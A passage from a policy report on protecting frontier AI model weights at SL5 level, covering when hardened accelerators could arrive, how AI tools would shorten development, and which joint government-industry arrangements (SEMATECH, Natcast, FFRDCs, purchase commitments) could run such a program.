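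The evidence from 2026 leaves the date uncertain. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organization METR in which AI performs over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, four years after the companies' date. IFP also reports conflicting measurements of recent progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate.

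Late protection would still have some value. AI companies replace their models often, so a chip that arrived in 2033 would protect that year's models. But if a rival state had stolen a model in 2029 that could do AI research, it could have used that model to develop its own successors and would have much less need to steal newer ones.

The risk of sabotage is a reason to continue even in that case. The Task Force's director argued that if China catches up, each side has more reason to damage the other's models, because losing weeks or months during automated research could leave a country permanently behind. Much of the security that protects weights from theft would also protect them from sabotage.

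The argument that the program would finish too late is therefore a strong objection to relying on new accelerators alone, but not to the rest of the program. It supports spending early on an inference site, shielded buildings, vetting and limits on outgoing data, which could be ready by 2029. The chip research would cost little compared with the buildings, and it would be insurance in case automation takes longer than the companies expect.

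### How much time could AI tools save?

AI tools already speed up some research. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 percent, each with five to seven days. Anthropic was testing its own product against two people, on a problem with a measurable score. Some security engineering tasks, above all formal proofs, also have measurable results.

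The tools are also improving quickly. IFP cites data suggesting that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and in May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put the figure nearer four months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow nearly fiftyfold in 39 months. A research plan fixed in January 2027 would be badly out of date by 2030, so the managers should revise it at every phase.

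Faster software work shortens only part of the schedule. If a share *f* of a task speeds up by a factor of *s*, the new time is the old time multiplied by 1 − *f* + *f*/*s*. If AI makes half of the research and half of the chip design five times faster, each will take 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 times as long.

- Research and design fall from 63 months to about 38. With 12 months for manufacturing and installation, the total is 50 months instead of 75, and the accelerator arrives in early 2031.
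- If AI did its half of the work instantly, the total would still be almost 44 months, and the accelerator would arrive in August 2030.

AI speeds up manufacturing and construction the least. A leading-edge chip spends months in the factory going through hundreds of steps, and a serious mistake means making new masks and starting again. AI can catch more mistakes before tapeout, but it doesn't make the factory run faster. A shielded building still needs permits, power, steel and welders. Vetting takes time because investigators have to interview people and wait for records. The final test attacks on the site also take time, since an attack that depends on recruiting an employee can't be done quickly.

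The same tools help attackers. IFP's sprint proposal warns that attackers can adopt a new tool immediately, whereas defenders often need evaluations and approvals first. According to IFP's analysis of CAISI's budget, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Yet in 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A public program can't assume its engineers will have the best tools unless someone arranges access in advance.

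An AI system that helps design a secure chip also needs protection, because an intruder might tamper with it to plant a weakness in the chip. Proof checking reduces this risk for software, but no comparable check covers a chip's physical layout and emissions, so people would still have to measure the finished hardware.

AI tools would save the most time if the chip maker also started early. Without the tools, initial research would take 15 months and chip design 24. If the tools shortened both by the same multiplier, the project would take about 35 months, including 12 for manufacturing and installation. The accelerator would then be ready in December 2029, just within the Task Force's window. Meeting that date would require contracts in January 2027, a chip maker that joins immediately, AI tools that work as well as assumed, and a first chip without a serious flaw.

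## Who should run a joint program of government and industry?

A chip maker can join a security program at the start only if an organization is ready to sign a contract with it, and no existing body is an obvious choice. DARPA pays for research but doesn't run facilities. The NSA knows the attackers but also breaks into computers itself. AI companies have no authority over each other. The United States and Britain have tried many ways to combine public money with private engineers, and the results suggest dividing the work on SL5 among several bodies.

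Six tests help to compare these arrangements:

- Access to secrets. Somebody in the program has to know how foreign services attack, and much of that knowledge is classified.
- The trust of rival companies, which won't describe their weaknesses to a body that a competitor controls.
- Rights to the results. A protection that one company owns does nothing for the others' weights.
- A buyer at the end, which the secure computers of the 1980s lacked because agencies waived their own requirements.
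- Steady money, since a new accelerator takes longer to develop than a president's term lasts.
- Independence from the companies and sites whose security it judges.

### SEMATECH, a consortium with matching funds

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in chip production, and the Pentagon worried about relying on foreign parts for its weapons. American chip and computer companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH in August 1987, which soon had 14 members. In December Congress authorized the Defense Department to support it. The government planned to pay $100 million a year, half of the consortium's budget. The National Academies estimated that the government eventually spent about $850 million, more than the high estimate for SL5 research in the previous section.

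The member companies ran the program. About 60 percent of the technical staff were their employees, usually on loan for two years, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office. DARPA oversaw the grant and attended board meetings, but Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to change the research. When the companies compared manufacturing problems, they often found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. Security engineers at rival AI companies might well find the same.

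SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, on building and using its own chip factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, so those suppliers were in danger of disappearing. The consortium moved money to them, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget went to outside research. The factory ended up running at only about 60 percent of capacity. GAO concluded that studying the suppliers early would have helped SEMATECH fund the right projects sooner and might have led to a cheaper factory. An SL5 program should therefore study its supply chain before it designs a building.

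The shift led SEMATECH to drop its work on testing, assembly and packaging. Coleman's panel later rated packaging and testing among the riskiest steps for tampering. Companies that set their own research agenda will choose what helps their business, and may leave out what a foreign intelligence service would attack.

Nobody has settled how much SEMATECH achieved. Its stated goal was world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it only to match Japan in equipment, and expected Japanese factories to still have higher yields, meaning that a higher share of the chips they made would work. American chip makers recovered in the 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and the boom in personal computers also helped them.

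Economists have argued mainly about whether the public money bought any extra research. In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared two explanations of what the consortium did. If it committed members to research that would benefit the whole industry, their research spending should have risen. If it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, their spending should have fallen. They found a small fall, and argued that sharing gives the government no reason to pay.

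Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, repeated the analysis with more companies and more years. They also found a small fall in spending, but they did not think it could show whether the subsidy was justified, because companies that agree on joint research may spend less in total even when some of the benefits spread to others. They were certain only that a substantial share of members found SEMATECH worth the price. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, and the members then paid more than before. This could also suggest that the companies no longer needed the subsidy by then, but it does not show whether they would have started SEMATECH without it.

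The same paper uses a simple model to explain why companies join. *N* members split a research budget equally, and each dollar of joint research is worth *β* dollars of a member's own research. Each member pays 1/*N* of that dollar and gets *β* in value, so a company gains by joining if *β* is greater than 1/*N*. With five AI companies, a dollar of joint security research has to be worth more than 20 cents to each of them. If the government pays half, the threshold falls to 10 cents.

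The model leaves out companies that benefit without joining. SEMATECH rewarded its members by letting them get equipment developed with its money six to nine months before anyone else, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. That reward would suit a security consortium poorly, because every month of exclusive access would leave other companies' weights less protected. The consortium would do better to let members shape the requirements and see test results early, and to let everyone buy the chip.

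SEMATECH passes the tests of trust, buyers and steady money. Its members used the equipment it helped develop, so it had customers from the beginning. But a consortium run by the AI companies would be a poor judge of their security. SEMATECH also spent about 80 percent of its research money on projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Encrypted links between accelerators might be ready in that time, but chips that withstand physical attack probably would not.

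### Natcast and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a consortium of government and companies for research on advanced chips. Officials decided that an independent nonprofit should run it. They appointed a committee to choose the first board, wrote a 250-page guide to creating the organization, and in January 2025, four days before the administration changed, signed a ten-year agreement with the nonprofit, Natcast.

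The agreement was worth up to $7.4 billion. Manufacturing Dive reports that $6.3 billion was for the center and $1.1 billion for work on advanced packaging. It required the department to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it restricted the government's usual right to end a contract at will. Natcast's supporters wanted to protect long-term research from changes in annual funding. One model was imec, a Belgian chip research center that was funded entirely with public money when it began in 1984 and by 2024 got 75 percent of its budget from industry.

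Natcast lost its funding seven months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive that the agreement had never been valid (Lutnick (2025)). He cited the Government Corporation Control Act, under which an agency may create a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. The CHIPS Act ordered the department to establish the center but has no provision for creating a corporation to run it. The Justice Department agreed with Lutnick, although it had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was legal.

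*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the government had also canceled three planned research sites, including one in Albany, New York, on which it had expected to spend up to $825 million at first. Natcast laid off most of its staff, and one former official said that almost everyone who had overseen the center at the Commerce Department had also left. Another estimated that carrying out Natcast's plans inside the government would take 200 to 300 people. Companies had spent years helping to plan the center, and a former official expected many to refuse to start again.

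An SL5 program could avoid Natcast's legal problem by being founded the way SEMATECH was. Private companies founded SEMATECH, and Congress then passed a law that let the Defense Department give it money. An SL5 program would be much harder to cancel by letter if a law named its operator, tasks and funding. Congress could still cut the annual budget, so member dues would be a useful second source of income.

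Lutnick also objected that many of Natcast's leaders had worked for or advised the administration that created it. The committee that chose its board included Jason Matheny, a former White House official who by then headed RAND. A program on weight security would have the same difficulty, because few people know the subject and many of them have advised the government, worked at an AI company, or both. Staggered terms and board members acceptable to both parties would help.

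IFP's 2025 submission to the White House proposed that the NSTC bring its members together to find and fix structural weaknesses in AI hardware, and use its public subsidy to spread the resulting intellectual property widely. NIST now distributes the NSTC's funding through an open call for semiconductor research, which accepts proposals of at least $10 million until September 2029. A hardened accelerator might qualify, but NIST wants applicants to propose a financial return for taxpayers, possibly through royalties. A royalty on a security feature gives chip makers a reason to leave it out.

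### Britain's Digital Security by Design

Britain's program, Digital Security by Design, began in 2019 with the narrower purpose of getting CHERI built into a fast processor, which no large chip maker had done. Cambridge and SRI had already spent years on CHERI, a processor design that gives every pointer bounds and permissions. The government put in £70 million, and industry promised another £117 million. Arm agreed to make the chip, and Microsoft, Google and several universities worked on software and tested the design.

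Arm's Morello board reached researchers in January 2022, a little over two years after the program started. Its four processor cores were based on a design that Arm sold for servers. In DARPA's SSITH program, a much simpler chip was due to be completed about six years after the program was announced. The British program had a head start because DARPA had paid for much of the earlier CHERI research, but having the chip maker in the program from the start clearly saved time.

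Arm built Morello for research and never promised to sell a commercial version. Smaller companies made the first products, which were for smaller devices. They include Codasip's core and microcontrollers announced by the British start-up SCI Semiconductor, which are based on a tiny CHERI core that Microsoft released as open source. None of these is a server processor, let alone an AI accelerator.

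The public money produced a convincing prototype and a group of engineers who knew how to use it, but no large customer. An SL5 program could sign a similar contract with an accelerator designer but also require, as Britain did not, that the designer offer the features in a product by a fixed date if the prototype passes agreed tests.

### Laboratories and centers that already handle secrets

IFP's sprint proposal would organize its full-scale SL5 sites like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department owns 17 laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. This model dates from 1943, when the University of California began running Los Alamos for the atomic bomb project. The contractor can hire scientists outside civil service rules, and the government keeps the land, equipment and secrets when it changes contractors. The Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories each spend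 several billion dollars a year, and Congress has funded both for more than 75 years.

Of these models, government ownership with a contractor as operator offers the best access to secrets and the steadiest funding. Its main weakness is the difficulty of choosing the operator. If one AI company ran the site, its rivals would not bring their weights there. A university or a defense contractor would be neutral but would have to learn how to run a frontier cluster. Sandia, which AT&T ran from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit, is a good precedent. For an SL5 site, the contract could also bar the operator from selling AI models.

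Some publicly funded research organizations already work as neutral testers. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a private organization, usually a nonprofit or part of a university, that works for an agency under a long-term contract. Federal rules let it see confidential government and company data that ordinary contractors can't, and in return it may not compete with companies for other federal work. MITRE, which built the demonstration security kernel in the 1970s, now runs several FFRDCs, including one on cybersecurity for NIST. An FFRDC with cleared staff could attack accelerators from every supplier and give each company only its own results.

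NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened in 2012. Companies contribute products and engineers without payment, and work with NIST to build a working example of a secure system and publish instructions for copying it. Rivals often join the same project because NIST sells nothing and favors no vendor. The work is public and uses existing products, so it suits the parts of SL5 that need careful assembly more than new research. A closed network that limits outgoing data would be a good first project.

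At the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in 2020, analysts with access to classified intelligence work with defense contractors and technology companies in an unclassified building and give them warnings they can use. Hundreds of companies take part, and the agency's AI Security Center belongs to the same organization. The Collaboration Center provides knowledge that no consortium could get by itself, but it does not develop chips, and some companies will hold back as long as the NSA's larger task is spying.

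### Paying for a result instead of research

None of these organizations can make a chip maker sell a hardened accelerator. An advance purchase commitment gives the company a commercial reason to do so. The buyer promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, at a set price, if it passes a test.

Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, used such promises. In July 2020, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own development, while other companies, including Moderna, received development money as well as orders. The government backed six vaccines because it expected some to fail, and four of them eventually reached Americans. Regulators had authorized the first two by December 2020, seven months after the program began.

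A commitment for accelerators would cost the government much less than buying them. By the estimate in the previous section, turning SL5 research into products would cost chip makers $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion. Spread over 500,000 accelerators, that is $2,400 to $10,200 each, or 8 to 34 percent of a $30,000 price. The government could promise to pay this premium on the first 500,000 accelerators that pass the test, whoever buys them. AI companies would pay the normal price, and the public would pay nothing if no chip passed.

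Testing whether a product meets the terms of a purchase commitment is much harder for secure chips than it was for vaccines. A clinical trial with tens of thousands of volunteers can clearly measure whether a vaccine works, but no trial can show that a chip will resist a state. The contract could instead specify an attack, such as six months of work by a named team with full access to the hardware, and require the buyer to pay if the team fails to extract a key. A chip maker would want the rules fixed in advance, even though a real attacker would not follow them. The purchase commitment therefore needs an independent tester, and an FFRDC could fill that role.

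The government could extend the commitments that IFP proposed for research on AI models to hardened chips without creating a new institution.

### Lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health industries

Somebody also has to check that companies use the protections properly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares how the United States enforces security in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards.

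Letting organizations vouch for their own security worked badly in health care and defense. Health regulators at first relied on organizations to assess how well they protected medical records. When regulators audited a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls and that some lacked multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

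An inspection body needs enough staff and legal power. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60 to cover more than a million organizations. A program that approves cloud services for federal agencies was so slow that some agencies used unapproved services instead. The electricity industry's own security body had only voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them until 2005, when Congress gave the body power to impose penalties. The law behind the chemical program expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the program's rules.

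Some of these problems would be smaller for AI, because a regulator would have to watch perhaps a dozen companies and could keep inspectors at every important site. Others, such as outdated guidance, would be worse. The chemical program did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and AI companies replace their hardware several times in that period. Rules that set a goal, such as a maximum rate at which data may leave an enclave, would last longer than rules that name a product. But a goal leaves more room for excuses, so an inspector has to approve each company's plan and then test it.

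Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI:

- The government sets and enforces security standards for developers of high-risk models.
- It requires them only of developers who sell to federal agencies.
- The industry certifies its own members.
- Companies regulate themselves, with help from the government on intelligence, testing and vetting.

The researchers judge that government enforcement could set the highest level of security, including protection against states, but would also burden companies most. Reaching SL5 will probably require enforcement eventually, since a company in a hurry could opt out under the other options. But the researchers had little public data on how secure the organizations actually were, so they could not say which system protects best, and their 17 interviews included few current employees of AI companies.

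Nuclear power also shows why the inspector should not run the program. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them, and critics thought it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two tasks to separate agencies. An office that has spent billions of dollars on a secure data center will likewise find it hard to report that the site is insecure.

### Where the SL5 proposals fit

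IFP's sprint has the broadest structure. The White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work of the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the NSF. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction, and vetted contractors would run the sites. The White House can get access to any classified information and settle disputes between agencies, provided the president stays interested. But its offices have no research budgets, and their staff and priorities change with each administration. IFP allows for this by choosing actions that would be worthwhile even without central coordination.

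The IAPS proposal relies more on existing agencies. DARPA would run the research through its two new program managers, and NIST's computer security staff would write the data center standard with help from CAISI and the NSA. This is the quickest way to start because DARPA already has the necessary legal powers and flexible contracts. DARPA passes the test of independence because it has no stake in any AI company and chooses its research teams by competition. However, its funding stops when a program ends, so it fails the tests of steady money and a final buyer.

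The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, has about 50 participants. One group consists of decision makers from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and government, and a technical group works on machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. The Task Force writes the standard, plans prototypes, and intends to propose research partnerships to agencies such as DARPA. Its greatest strength is that rival companies already talk to each other there. It cannot order anyone to do anything, and it has no laboratory or purchasing budget on the scale of the problem. It resembles SEMATECH before Congress and the members funded it, and it could grow into a similar consortium.

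In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes a much larger role for the state. A White House task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials would sort models into tiers of risk. The government would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the highest tier, it would audit the data centers, require security clearances, and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold presents the cost as a joint investment that would strengthen the companies. The plan would address the competitive pressure that voluntary plans do not, but it also raises the most serious objection to any government role.

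### Who would control the models?

A government site that held several companies' best models would give great power to whoever controlled it. Officials could run the models for their own purposes, copy them, or refuse a company access to its own work. If the models were also state secrets, journalists, courts and most members of Congress would struggle to discover abuse. Arnold, who has written a book on excessive government secrecy, accepts this drawback for high-risk models.

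The objection is strong against government custody but weak against research grants, published standards and chips that anyone can buy. Hardware could reduce the danger at a government site if the accelerators decrypted the weights only with two keys, one held by the company and the other by the site's operator. The operator could then guard a model but could not run it without the company's key. A law could also forbid the government from using a company's model without a contract or a court order. No safeguard would stop a government determined to ignore the law, but doing nothing carries a similar risk, because a stolen model would give a foreign government the same power.

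A program could also entrench the largest companies. SEMATECH's minimum dues of $1 million a year kept smaller chip makers out, and ten non-members that GAO consulted had received little or no benefit from its research. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules favor companies with the most money. Charging small members less and publishing results for free would help, and rules that apply only to the most capable models would exempt most companies.

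### Can governments protect the models better?

Intelligence services have often broken into the institutions that would run an SL5 program, and IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation files of about 21.5 million people, the same kind of vetting records that AI companies now hope to benefit from. American officials blamed China for the theft.

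These cases suggest that government custody alone would not keep weights safe. They also don't show that companies would do better, since spies have focused on governments for longer and companies have less reason to disclose what they lose. It would be sensible to give the government the tasks that only it can do, such as sharing intelligence, vetting and running realistic test attacks, and to avoid collecting every company's weights in one place. If several companies do share a site, each needs its own enclave, keys and exit, so that a break-in exposes only one model.

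### Would cooperation break antitrust law?

Competing companies that discuss what they will buy and when they will release products risk breaking antitrust law. Congress reduced this risk for research in 1984 by giving registered consortia what Flamm and Wang call a partial exemption. Courts must weigh a consortium's benefits against its harm to competition, and a company that sues and wins can collect only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Later amendments extended the exemption to joint production and some standards work.

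Joint research on hardened chips and a shared list of requirements fit fairly well within these rules. A joint promise to buy only from chip makers that meet the requirements is riskier, because a few AI companies account for so much of the demand. An agreement that all companies activate SL5 on the same day and accept the same delay would be the riskiest, because it limits what they offer customers, but it would also do the most to remove the competitive pressure against strict security.

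The government can authorize such an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense. Participants act under official supervision and get a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A regulation that applied to every company would make the agreement unnecessary.

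### Foreign staff and allies

Most researchers in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad, according to IFP. Many have become citizens and could get clearances, but many others could not. Export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export to that engineer's country. If the whole program were secret, companies would have to divide their teams by citizenship or keep their best people out of the work.

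Foreign companies are even harder to exclude. TSMC makes the leading accelerators in Taiwan, SK Hynix supplies memory from South Korea, and Arm is British. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States. By 1995 SEMATECH was working with foreign companies on the next generation of silicon wafers, because the industry could no longer be divided neatly by country. It reorganized as International SEMATECH in 1999, with membership open to foreign chip makers, and they soon made up five of its 13 members.

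Keeping allies out can also lead them to duplicate the work. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the atomic bomb. Britain built its own by 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. An SL5 program should limit its secret work mainly to attack methods and test results, and do the engineering in the open or under ordinary commercial confidentiality. Allied agencies that already share intelligence with the United States could join the secret work.

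### How the models compare

The records suggest dividing the work among several bodies. DARPA could run the research with at least one accelerator designer under contract. A consortium that grew out of the Task Force could write the companies' common requirements and collect their promises to buy. An FFRDC, with the NSA's help, could test the results by attacking them, and a separate office could inspect the companies. Because this arrangement needs more coordination than a single agency would, one official with a budget approved by Congress should have the power to settle disputes between the bodies, a power nobody had over the Pentagon's chip assurance laboratories.

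The ratings below rest on the records described above, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down.

| Model | Access to secrets | Rivals' trust | Rights to results | Buyer at the end | Steady money | Independence | Closest SL5 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium, like SEMATECH | Weak | Strong | Members first, others later | Strong | Good | Weak | IFP's role for the NSTC |
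| Nonprofit operator, like Natcast | Weak | Untested | Sharing planned | None | Failed after seven months | Disputed | None |
| Research contract with a chip maker, like Digital Security by Design | Weak | Fair | Partly open | None promised | Fixed term | Fair | None |
| DARPA program | Strong | Fair | Set by contract | None promised | Fixed term | Good | IAPS's two managers |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated site | Strong | Depends on the operator | Set by contract | The government | Strong | Weak for its own site | IFP's full-scale sites |
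| FFRDC | Strong | Good | Confidential reports | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| NIST's center of excellence | Weak | Good | Public | None | Fair | Good | IAPS's NIST-led standard |
| NSA's collaboration center | Strong | Fair | Warnings only | None | Good | Fair | Part of IFP's intelligence sharing |
| Advance purchase commitment | Not needed | Good | Maker keeps them | Strong | Good once signed | Needs an outside tester | None for chips |
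| White House-led process | Strong | Fair | Not settled | Could direct agencies | Weak | Weak | IFP's sprint; Arnold's task force |
| Nonprofit task force | Weak | Strong | Published standard | None | Depends on donors | Fair | SL5 Task Force |
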